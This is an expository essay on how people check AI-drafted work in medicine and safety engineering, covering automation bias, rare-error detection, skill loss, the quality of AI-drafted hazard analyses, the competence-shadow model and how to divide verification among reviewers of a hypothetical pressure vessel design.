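Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites Skitka and colleagues, who argue that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to work through all the information they have. In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. In their explanation, busy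 people attend to whatever seems to need attention, and an aid that has usually been right does not seem to need it.

A later mammography study supports that explanation. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed they also spent less time looking. Some may therefore never have examined the evidence against the AI well enough to weigh it. If so, asking a reviewer to think critically about a draft will not help much unless the reviewer also goes back to the drawing or the site.

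Training in the use of AI does not seem to solve the problem either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial, run in Pakistan that summer, of physicians who had already trained in using AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a university talk, reports that accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when the model gave a confident but wrong diagnosis.

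The talk summary gives that figure as a drop relative to physicians who had no AI, which would mean that bad advice was worse than none. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, instead gives the comparison group as physicians who received error-free AI advice. In that case, part of the drop may only reflect the lack of good advice. In another trial described in the same talk, training in AI literacy raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. Training can evidently make people much better at using these tools while leaving them vulnerable to the tools' mistakes.

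An explanation or a source should help checkers by giving them something to test. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 dermatology physicians, most of them well past their training. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. They judged whether the citations supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. The errors in the AI's answers were ones it had made itself, not ones planted for the study.

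With the AI, the physicians' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's answer in its citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed to support it.

The numbers are small, and a physician who was already half persuaded may have read the citations more generously. But the danger is familiar in engineering. Suppose an AI calculates the strength of a bracket and cites a clause of a design standard. The clause contains the formula, but it applies only to steady loads, and this bracket is on a vibrating engine. Anyone can confirm that the clause exists, but it takes someone who knows how brackets on engines fail to see that it is the wrong one.

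Reasons written by the AI itself can do the same. In the tutoring experiment, the written reasoning significantly increased the share of wrong answers on the cases GPT-4 got wrong, whereas highlighting the relevant words had no significant effect. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews physician trials, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

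A project also cannot rely on checkers to know when they are likely to be wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence did not vary with the tool's accuracy. Recording reviewers' confidence on a sign-off form would have done little to reveal their errors.

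### When experts reject good advice

Experts also make the opposite mistake. Chen and colleagues report that the experienced tutors often overrode the AI when it was right. The teaching experts tested by Dong and colleagues changed their own scores in only 17% of the cases where the AI was correct, though in some of those cases they already agreed with it. They changed 21% of their scores where the researchers had planted an error, but keeping the original score was usually the safe choice in those cases.

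Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, suggest that experts get tired of weighing advice. In their experiment, people made a series of personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less and less of its advice, even though all of it was sound and nobody learned the results of their decisions. The decline was smaller when the AI gave advice on only some of the decisions. The study measured self-perceived expertise, which may differ from actual expertise.

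In a safety project, rejecting good advice is usually less harmful than accepting bad advice, unless the rejected advice was a warning. If an AI lists 40 concerns about a design and 38 are trivial, a tired specialist may dismiss the two that matter.

### Experts judging a neighbouring field

The experts discussed so far were working in their own fields, but a firm short of specialists may well give an AI draft to an experienced engineer from a neighbouring field. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that this can be worse than asking a novice, who finds nothing familiar and so works slowly and asks questions. Mars reasons that experts learn to recognise patterns quickly and have good reason to trust that recognition. When a problem from another field looks familiar but has different causes, they recognise the wrong pattern and feel no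 doubt. Careful thought may not correct the mistake, because they reason with the methods of their own field.

An engineer who has spent 20 years on factory machinery might review an AI-drafted hazard analysis for a hospital ventilator. The draft states that on any internal fault the device shall cut power to the motor and enter its safe state, which would leave the patient without air. The engineer might miss the error, because cutting power is right for a press or a saw and they have approved similar sentences many times. A newcomer might catch it by asking what happens to the patient.

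Mars expects such errors to be most common where two fields share a vocabulary, people want an immediate answer, and feedback comes late. All three conditions are common in engineering reviews. The paper is theoretical, however, and has no new data, and much of the research it cites supports only a weaker claim. In some of the cited studies, for example, political forecasters did little better than chance, and surgeons recommended surgery more readily than other physicians did. These findings suggest that expertise has limits and shapes how people see a problem, but they do not show that experts do worse than novices on the same unfamiliar task.

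The experiments on checking AI output also leave open whether expertise misleads people outside their field. One of the videos used by Dong and colleagues placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis, when it happens before the division begins. The AI flagged this error, but all 12 experts, whose qualification was in teaching, had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One of them said they lacked the knowledge to judge it, which is slight evidence against the idea that experts feel no doubt outside their field. Perhaps the others didn't recognise that they lacked this knowledge, but without a group of novices for comparison, we can't tell whether their expertise misled them or just didn't help.

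A direct test would give the ventilator draft to ventilator specialists, factory engineers and people with no engineering background, and count how many in each group object. Until someone runs this test, a firm can reasonably assume that an engineer from a neighbouring field will miss more than a specialist. It is still a conjecture that the engineer will also miss more than someone with no engineering background.

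### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

In the mammography study, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. A good modern model may be wrong far less often on routine work, but this could make its errors harder to catch, because people tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Part of the effect follows from sensible behaviour. Suppose that each item gives the checker an impression of how suspicious it looks. Scores for correct items scatter around 0 and scores for wrong items around *d*, both with a standard deviation of 1. More expertise means a larger *d*. If a share *p* of the items is wrong, a checker who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should reject every item that scores above

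*t* = *d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*

As errors become rarer, the threshold *t* rises. A checker with *d* = 2 misses 28% of the errors when 30% of items are wrong. When only 2% are wrong, the same checker, with equal knowledge and care, misses 83%. A better expert, with *d* = 3, misses 42% at that lower error rate.

The total number of errors that get through still falls, from about 85 to 17 per 1,000 items. But a safety engineer who had measured the 28% miss rate in a trial with many planted errors, and applied it to the better AI, would expect only 6. The checker can deliberately lower the threshold for rejecting an item. If missing an error counts as 100 times worse than a false alarm, the checker with *d* = 2 misses only 9% of the errors in the 2% case, but rejects 26% of the correct items, or about 255 per 1,000 items checked, which few projects would tolerate for long.

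Measurements of people labelling data are consistent with the direction of this model. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of the target cases, and raised fewer false alarms, when the targets were rarer. In one version, where 10% of the cases were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. Pooling several people's judgements generally reduced errors, but not in that condition, because a majority vote fails when most of the voters miss the target. If three independent reviewers each miss 55% of the errors, a majority vote misses 57%. Stopping the work whenever any one reviewer objects would miss only 17%, but would raise more false alarms.

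A large trial in pathology gives some reason for optimism. The AI in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) displayed a wrong prediction in only 120 of 5,264 cases, or 2.3%. Pathologists did harm by adopting an AI error, on the trial's strict definition, in 12 cases, a tenth of those with wrong predictions. This looks much better than the mammography results, but the comparison is limited because the trial counted harm rather than missed errors. Agreeing with the AI's mistake did no harm if the pathologist would have got a difficult case wrong anyway.

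How often a tool makes errors may also affect how much people rely on it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants could then bid for the chance to use it to earn 50 cents. Those who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21. People responded to the errors they saw, but rather weakly. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of good drafts and no bad ones has even less reason to be suspicious.

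Airport security has the same problem with weapons in luggage, so its screening systems insert pictures of fictitious weapons to keep screeners alert. An engineering firm could also seed faults into AI drafts, as long as it recorded each one and removed it before anyone built from the draft. The reviewer would see errors more often, and the firm could measure how many the reviewer catches. However, the person who invents the faults has to think of the right ones. Wrong signs and swapped units are easy to plant, but a false assumption about the surroundings takes a domain expert to invent as well as to find.

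### Whether working with AI builds or erodes the skill

People have usually learned to find errors by doing the work themselves and seeing the results of their mistakes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether AI interferes with that learning. They gave 52 programmers, most of them junior, tasks that used an unfamiliar Python library, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the part of the quiz closest to checking AI output.

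The AI group did not finish significantly faster. Members who used the assistant mainly to ask for explanations tended to score better than those who let it write the code, but they had chosen to work that way and may already have been more diligent. The experiment covered one short session, so it does not show whether the others would have caught up within a month. Still, it suggests that junior engineers who delegate drafting learn less about what can go wrong in a draft.

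Experienced people may lose skill as well. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28% of patients in the months before the centres introduced it and in 22% in the months after.

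This was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may have changed over the same period, and the examinations that doctors still did without AI may have differed from those they did with it. Searching a moving image for a small growth is also a perceptual skill that probably fades faster than knowledge of how a pressure vessel fails. The six-point drop should not be applied to engineers, but there is little reason to think they are immune to losing skill.

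Feedback may matter more for engineers than for programmers or physicians. A programmer finds out within seconds if code does not run. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a structural engineer who approves a beam may hear nothing for 20 years, even if the approval was wrong and the beam has held only by luck. An engineer who mostly reviews AI drafts also gets less practice at the calculations. Regularly doing a few jobs without AI, then comparing the results with the AI's drafts, would restore some of the feedback and practice, but would take up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

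## How starting from an AI-drafted hazard analysis affects what reviewers find

In most of the experiments above, the checkers saw a wrong answer, such as a wrong diagnosis or a planted bug. A hazard analysis can also fail by omitting a hazard, which leaves the reviewer no incorrect statement to catch.

Suppose an AI drafts the hazard analysis for an infusion pump, and one row rates air in the line as harmless. An experienced nurse who reads that row will probably object. The draft also omits the hazard that gravity can empty the drug into the patient if someone hangs the pump well above the bed with its syringe badly clamped. The nurse has to think of this hazard while reading forty rows about other things, which may all be correct, so reading them more carefully won't help much.

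Reviewers can spot omissions more easily when they have a list of what should be there. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent a nuclear plant accident involving a ruptured steam generator tube, then analyse how the operators might fail, using a method developed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Two experts in the method reviewed the result. The nuclear engineering was coherent, but the analysis had skipped required steps, including the timeline of events and the breakdown of the operators' tasks. The experts could cite the missing steps by number because the method's guidance lists them. A current model with the guidance in its prompt would probably skip fewer. But no guidance lists every hazard of a particular plant, so reviewers can't check for missing hazards in the same way.

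### How good the drafts are

The most detailed measurements from 2026 concern cars. Under ISO 26262, engineers take a malfunction and a driving situation and describe what could happen. They then grade how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A table in the standard converts the three grades into an integrity level from A to D, or "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

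*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 such cases from real industrial projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 of them. Another model scored the written answers against the engineers' text, and its scores agreed closely with those of certified safety engineers on a sample of 180 answers.

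With three solved examples in the prompt, the models were almost perfect at naming who was at risk, but they did badly at describing how the situation leads to harm, where the best score was 0.20 out of 1. GPT-5.5 assigned the correct integrity level in 41.5% of cases and had the highest score, 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. A few fixed rules, such as grading the harm as most severe whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171 on the same measure and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Expert disagreement probably explains little of the models' poor performance, since the two engineers who reviewed each case agreed on about 90% of the entries.

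Wrongly grading a hazard as QM is close to deleting it. The models did this in 14.9% of the cases that engineers had put at level A, B or C, and in 41.0% when the prompt asked them to write out their reasoning first. A reviewer can still question the row, but if nobody does, the project will set no integrity level for that hazard.

Wu and colleagues trace many of the poor descriptions to missing context. In one example, the engineers wrote that the car produces drive force on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 m ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. As printed, the scenario supplied to the model gives the speeds and the distance but doesn't mention a slope. The model omitted the distance it was given, but it could hardly have included the slope. A reviewer who had only the scenario and the model's sentence could hardly have known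 about the slope either.

The benchmark makes the task easier by supplying the malfunction, so it doesn't measure whether a model would have identified it unprompted. The nine models tested did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better.

Software can expose some omissions. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* argues that simply asking a model to list hazards gives inconsistently structured output that is hard to trace. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis), a method for checking each command a controller can give for four ways it could be unsafe, such as coming too late. The tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of failure, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why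 none applies.

An omitted combination then shows up as a blank in the table. However, the model also writes the list of controllers and commands. If it lists the pump and the alarm but omits the nurse who hangs the pump up, the table will look complete with no rows about the nurse. The result also depends on the model. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of Claude models that included Opus 4.8 recovered all eight of the researchers' principles for governing such a tool, while a weaker pair recovered three. These counts came from a keyword search, so the comparison is rough.

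Completeness is hard to measure because there is seldom a full set of correct answers to compare against. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) reports that no structured dataset of STPA results exists, although missing a single unsafe action can leave a critical risk uncovered. Some researchers measure similarity to past work instead. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) compares each AI-written scenario with the closest match among real reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and found that the choice of model and prompt materially affected the scores. This is a reasonable test of realism, but a plausible accident that nobody has yet reported would score poorly even though an analyst needs to know about it.

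An older result shows that similarity to an expert's analysis can be misleading. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, tested GPT-4o and three other models of its generation on a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team goes through a plant's drawings and asks what would happen if, say, a pipe had no flow or too much pressure. All four models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one that experts had prepared, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A 2024 study by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas, cited in Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* (2026), found that about half of the unsafe control actions from ChatGPT-4 needed expert correction. Newer models should produce fewer invalid scenarios, but these figures don't show whether they also leave out fewer hazards.

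In two papers for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, people judged the AI drafts. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, prompted a model through the HAZOP of a portable water production system in several steps. Experts on the system then reviewed the model's output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The paper separates tasks where current tools can help from those that still call for caution. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared AI-written hazard analyses and safety requirements with experienced engineers' versions. She sees promise in AI for documentation, traceability and passing on knowledge, but not as a replacement for the engineers.

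*Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) reports the most favourable result for starting with an AI draft. ChatGPT drafted risk analyses for four kinds of machine, including motorised gates and printing presses. After rounds of expert feedback, the analyses fully matched the established answers. ChatGPT also suggested scenarios and edge cases beyond these. This is good evidence that an expert can guide a draft to a known result. But a new machine has no established answer, so the expert has to decide without one when the list of hazards is long enough.

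### The competence shadow

Siddique models how an AI draft changes what its reviewer finds. In his model, the reviewer's thinking narrows to what the AI was competent to consider, an effect he calls the competence shadow. Four mechanisms cause it, and each reduces the reviewer's chance of finding a hazard that the draft leaves out. The numbers are Siddique's illustrative values for how much of that chance remains.

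- **Scope framing, *α* = 0.8.** The reviewer adopts the draft's categories. If an AI sorts the hazards of a care robot into mechanical failures and collisions, the reviewer can easily add another collision. It is harder to think of a resident with dementia who doesn't understand the warning signal.
- **Attention, *β* = 0.3.** Checking the rows already on the page takes 70% of the effort, which leaves 30% for a fresh search.
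- **Confidence, *η* = 0.7.** A reviewer who thinks of a hazard that the AI did not list may doubt it, and drops 30% of such findings.
- **Time, *γ* = 0.6.** Managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the time for the analysis, for example from 40 hours to 24.

Let *h* be the share of all hazards that one engineer working alone finds, *m* the share the AI model finds, and *k* the number of engineers. Siddique gives a formula for the expected share found, *Q*, under each of four working orders.

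When the AI goes first, engineers review its draft and add to it:

*Q* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × [1 − (1 − *αβηγh*)ᵏ]

In separate analyses, the engineers and the AI work without seeing each other's results, and a lead analyst combines them:

*Q* = 1 − *ρs* − (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *h*)ᵏ(1 − *m*)

The term *ρs* represents shared blind spots, which are hazards that everyone misses for the same reason. Siddique sets *ρ* at 0.3 and *s* at 0.4, so everyone misses the same 12% of hazards.

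When the AI does only clerical work, such as formatting and cross-references, the engineers do all the safety reasoning:

*Q* = *h*(1 − *εδ*)

Here *ε* is the chance that clerical work changes the analysis, as when an AI asked to tidy a table merges two different hazards, and *δ* is the share of hazards this would affect. With *ε* at 0.03 and *δ* at 0.5, the loss is 1.5%.

When the human goes first, an engineer completes an analysis and then asks the AI what is missing:

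*Q* = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a*(1 − *r*)*m*

The engineer accepts a share *a* of the AI's new hazards, and *r* measures how far the engineer's analysis narrows the AI's search. Siddique sets *a* at 0.7 and *r* at 0.3.

To work through the AI-first case, suppose one engineer finds 85% of hazards alone and the AI finds 65%. The four reductions multiply to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.101. The reviewer's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed is therefore 0.101 × 0.85, or about 8.6%, compared with 85% when working alone. The AI missed 35% of the hazards, so

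*Q* = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68

The project ends up with 68% of the hazards, whereas the engineer would have found 85% without AI. For the other three orders, Siddique gets 88% for separate, 84% for clerical and 90% for human first.

### Which of the model's conclusions hold up

These figures depend on values that Siddique chose as plausible, and he states that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The attention value has the largest effect. It implies that a reviewer who spends 30% of the effort on a fresh search finds 30% as many hazards, but reviewers usually find more in the first hour than in the tenth, so the real loss should be smaller.

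The code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues allows a rough check. Developers who started from GPT-4's review, which already contained 42% of the planted faults, ended with 50%, the same as without it. They therefore found only about 14% of the faults GPT-4 had missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points), when they would normally have found half. That is about 28% of their usual rate, compared with the 17% obtained by multiplying Siddique's first three values. The estimate mixes a median with an average, and the faults GPT-4 missed may have been hard for people too, but it suggests that the effect exists and can be large, at least in code.

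Siddique also derives how good the AI must be before an AI-first review by one engineer is no worse than the engineer alone:

*m* ≥ *h*(1 − *αβηγ*) / (1 − *αβηγh*)

He gives the threshold as 0.74, but with his values the formula gives 0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914, or about 0.84. Someone using 0.74 as a rule would accept an AI that found 75% of hazards, but the project would then find only 77% of them, compared with 85% without the AI.

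A firm could use the same relation without estimating four separate effects. If the AI finds 65% of hazards and an engineer working alone finds 85%, starting from the AI draft matches the engineer alone when the reviewer catches 57% of what the AI missed (0.20 / 0.35). The firm can measure that catch rate by deleting known hazards from a finished analysis and counting how many a reviewer puts back.

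Siddique's comparison of working orders also needs correcting, because it uses three engineers for separate analyses (88%) but only one for AI first (68%). With one engineer each, the formulas give 84% for separate analyses and 68% for AI first; with three each, they give 88% and 73%. Separate analyses are still ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 20.

The AI contributes almost nothing to that 88%. Under the same formula, three engineers without AI also reach 88%, and adding the AI raises the figure by less than a fifth of a percentage point. Three engineers who each find 85% of hazards together miss little except their shared blind spots, which the formula assumes the AI misses too. The formulas also treat blind spots inconsistently, because the AI-first and human-first ones have no term for them. If the blind-spot term applied to an engineer working alone, that engineer would find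 78% of hazards, not 85%.

In practice, an AI working separately may add more than this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals. Two human reviewers made the same points only 3.4% of the time, and a human and an AI 5.1% of the time. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. Criticism of a paper is more open-ended than a HAZOP, so hazard analysts probably overlap more. But two analysts who each found 85% of all hazards would have nearly three-quarters of their combined list in common, and Siddique expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees for the same system. If analysts differ that much, each finds far less than 85% of the hazards, and a separate AI list could add more.

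How time is treated makes a bigger difference. Siddique's worked example applies the 40% time cut only to the AI-first order. The table assumes one engineer and applies the same conditions to every order.

| Working order | Siddique's result | One engineer, full time | One engineer, 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 85% | 85% | 51% |
| AI first | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Separate analyses | 88% (three engineers) | 84% | 76% |
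| AI for clerical work only | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Human first | 90% | 90% | 67% |

With full time, the AI-first order comes last by a wide margin. With 40% less time, it does slightly better than the human-first order and much better than having no AI. The model exaggerates this reversal by assuming that an engineer with 40% less time finds 40% fewer hazards, but the direction is believable because the AI's share doesn't depend on the engineer's hours. An AI draft may help a team that is already short of time, but it may leave a team worse off than before if the team is given less time because the draft exists.

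In the model, separate analyses find at least as much as an AI-first review with the same people and time, whatever values are used. This assumes that both formulas treat blind spots alike and that seeing the draft doesn't make people better at finding hazards the draft missed. The second assumption could fail for a novice who learns from the draft how to think about the system.

The evidence that human first beats no AI is weaker, because Siddique's formula starts from the engineer's own result and only adds to it, so it cannot show a loss. Yet an engineer who knows that an AI will fill the gaps may search less hard the first time. It is also unclear whether separate analyses or human first is better, since their order in the table depends on the blind-spot term that only one of them has. An experiment could settle much of this by giving safety engineers the same system to analyse under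 each working order, with equal time. It would build on *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which varied how people and ChatGPT work together on an STPA of an automatic emergency brake.

Until then, it seems sensible for engineers to write their own list of hazards before they open the AI's draft. This gives up much of the time saving, so firms will be tempted to skip it. Nobody can tell from the finished table which order the engineers followed, so the project has to record when they completed their own list and when they first saw the draft.

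### Review volume and time pressure

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that drafts about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. Liang and Sin want it to shift engineers' effort from drafting to critical review. If a team discussed each row for five minutes, the review would take almost 17 hours, and none of that time would go to hazards missing from the draft. Siddique notes that some vendors promise to cut certification effort by 60% to 80%, and a manager who has budgeted for such a saving is unlikely to approve 17 hours of review.

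The best data on what happens to review when drafting speeds up come from ordinary software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the company adopts them. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

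The number of changes grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of changes, down from 39%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

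Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't prove that they stopped looking. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to adoption, so reviewers evidently still took care over some of them. But the steady three a month suggests that the company had a fixed capacity for thorough review, and that the extra changes were approved without it.

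The share of changes that undid an earlier one stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is fair evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but much weaker evidence that the lighter review missed nothing, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI mainly for safer changes.

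The study involved business software, where a company can usually withdraw a bad change once customers complain. An omission in a hazard analysis takes longer to come to light, and a patient may be harmed first. If nobody thought of the badly clamped syringe, the analysis will look as good as any other until a pump hangs too high above a patient. A firm that tracks corrections to its hazard analyses could therefore see no change in their number for years while its reviewers find less and less.

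## Dividing verification among people with different knowledge

A nurse who has set up infusion pumps can spot the hazard of a badly clamped syringe but probably can't check the program that drives the pump's motor, while an engineer who can check the program may never have seen a pump in use on a ward. Finding both kinds of error requires both people, and someone has to decide what each of them will check.

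### Why one person seldom knows enough

Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into five dimensions:

- domain knowledge, which covers the physics of the system and the way a failure in one part spreads to others
- standards expertise, which covers the safety standards and the process of getting a product approved
- operational experience, which comes from finding faults in working systems and investigating incidents
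- contextual understanding, or knowing how the surroundings change the harm that a failure can do
- judgement, a sense of how likely and how serious a problem is, which people develop by making predictions and seeing how they turn out

Domain expertise, as earlier sections used the term, combines domain knowledge, operational experience and context. Siddique separates them because people often have one without the others. To illustrate context, he grades the severity of a robot arm's unexpected movement as low in a supervised assembly cell, high in a clinic whose patients have limited mobility, and critical in the home of someone with dementia, who may not respond to a warning. An engineer who understands the arm's motors could still get these grades wrong without knowing enough about where the arm is used.

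Few people have all five because each takes years of different work. A compliance specialist may know ISO 26262 by heart without understanding a car's controls well enough to recognise a new kind of failure. An academic may know the theory but have seen few systems fail. Some engineers become strong in several dimensions by moving between design and safety work over a career, but Siddique points out that a company can't plan its reviews around having such an engineer available.

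The scheme is conceptual, and nobody has measured engineers against it. Siddique also depicts a team's competence as the highest score any member has in each dimension. That holds only if the member who knows most about an item checks it and the others listen, so the assignment of items matters.

Siddique thinks that language models are strongest on standards and documentation, and that more documents will not give them experience, context or judgement. This may be too pessimistic about experience, since a current model can draw on far more published accident reports than any engineer has read. But its output can't account for the operators of one vessel opening a bypass on cold mornings unless someone has written that down. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), which draws on 21 interviews with firms, clients, insurers, regulators and others, makes the same point about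 engineering firms, warning that AI cannot retrieve expertise that nobody has recorded.

### What each reviewer can and cannot see

Siddique outlines three profiles that together cover all five dimensions. A safety engineer is strong on standards and judgement, a field expert on domain knowledge and context, and a test engineer on operational experience and context. The table adds other people who usually handle an AI draft. Its entries are generalisations, and a particular operator may well be able to follow the equations.

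| Reviewer | Can usually see | Tends to miss | Needs to receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who runs the AI | Output that ignores the request, wrong or missing input files, answers that change from run to run | Their own misreading of the task, errors outside their field | The original brief and source documents |
| Discipline specialist | A wrong method, an unrealistic value, a case the formula does not cover | How people really use the plant, errors in neighbouring fields | The inputs with their sources, a calculation they can rerun |
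| Safety engineer | Skipped steps in the method, hazards without a safeguard, inconsistent severity grades | Equipment or habits that the system description leaves out | The hazard analysis, a description that operators have confirmed |
| Operator or maintainer | Equipment missing from the drawing, procedures nobody follows, valves nobody can reach | Errors in equations and code | Plain statements about each operating state, time at the equipment |
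| Test engineer | Behaviour that departs from the specification, slow responses, odd reactions to a failed sensor | Missing or wrong requirements, unless a test happens to expose them | The exact version of the program, expected results from someone other than the AI |
| Approver | Missing evidence, checks by the wrong person, unsettled disputes | Most technical errors outside their own field | A record of who checked what against which evidence, including objections |

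The engineer who runs the AI is often the only person who knows which inputs it was given. If the AI never had the latest drawing, nobody can tell from the draft hazard analysis, so the engineer should hand over a list of the inputs with it.

An operator will learn little from reading 40 pages of control logic, so someone has to turn the draft's assumptions into statements the operator can confirm or deny, such as "steam can reach the vessel only through valve V3". Gren and Dobslaw (2026), in *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, describe a similar difficulty in building AI software for companies. Subject experts often don't know how to write and maintain tests, while technical staff lack the knowledge to judge the output. Gren and Dobslaw want firms to hire experts with technical skills and give them simpler tools. A firm could also pair an operator, who names the situations that worry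 them, with a test engineer, who turns those situations into tests.

*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people reviewing AI-written software should examine selected evidence, such as the main decisions, assumptions and uncertainties, instead of the whole output. The proposal is untested, but it would suit an approver, who does not have time to read everything. However, an AI that selects the evidence will leave out any assumption it has not recognised as one. For example, if it has taken for granted that only one pipe supplies steam, it will not list this as a doubtful point. Someone other than the AI should therefore choose part of what the reviewers see.

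### One allocation for a pressure vessel

In this invented example, steam heats a solvent in a pressure vessel, and two safeguards keep the vessel from bursting. At 9 bar above atmospheric pressure, a trip (a program connected to a pressure sensor) closes a shut-off valve in the steam line. If the pressure still reaches 10 bar, a relief valve on top of the vessel opens by itself and lets vapour escape. An AI drafts the hazard analysis, calculates the required size of the relief valve and writes the trip logic.

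The draft takes as its worst case a steam control valve that sticks open, so that the heater delivers 600 kW. Evaporating a kilogram of the solvent takes 300 kJ, so the relief valve must pass

*W* = *Q* / *λ* = 600 / 300 = 2 kg/s

where *Q* is the heat supplied and *λ* the heat needed per kilogram. The AI chooses a valve that passes 2.4 kg/s, and a program that repeats the calculation agrees.

On cold mornings, however, the operators open a hand valve on a bypass pipe, which carries steam round both the control valve and the shut-off valve and adds 300 kW. If the control valve then sticks, the vessel produces 900 / 300 = 3 kg of vapour a second, more than the relief valve can pass. The trip would stop the steam in the main line, and the relief valve could handle the flow due to the bypass alone, but engineers normally size a relief valve on the assumption that the trip may fail.

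The table gives one way to divide the checks.

| Step | Who checks | What they check | Against which evidence | Who decides a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator and maintainer | Whether the drawing shows every valve, bypass and operating state | The vessel itself, maintenance records | Nobody has to, because they can go and look |
| 2 | Safety engineer, with the operator and process engineer | Whether the hazard analysis lists every cause of high pressure | Their own list, written before they saw the draft | Safety engineer; a disputed cause stays on the list until evidence rules it out |
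| 3 | Process engineer | Which cause needs the largest relief flow, and whether the data fit the solvent | The list from step 2, heater and solvent data | Process engineer |
| 4 | A program, run by the engineer who used the AI | The arithmetic and units of the sizing | The inputs from step 3 | Process engineer |
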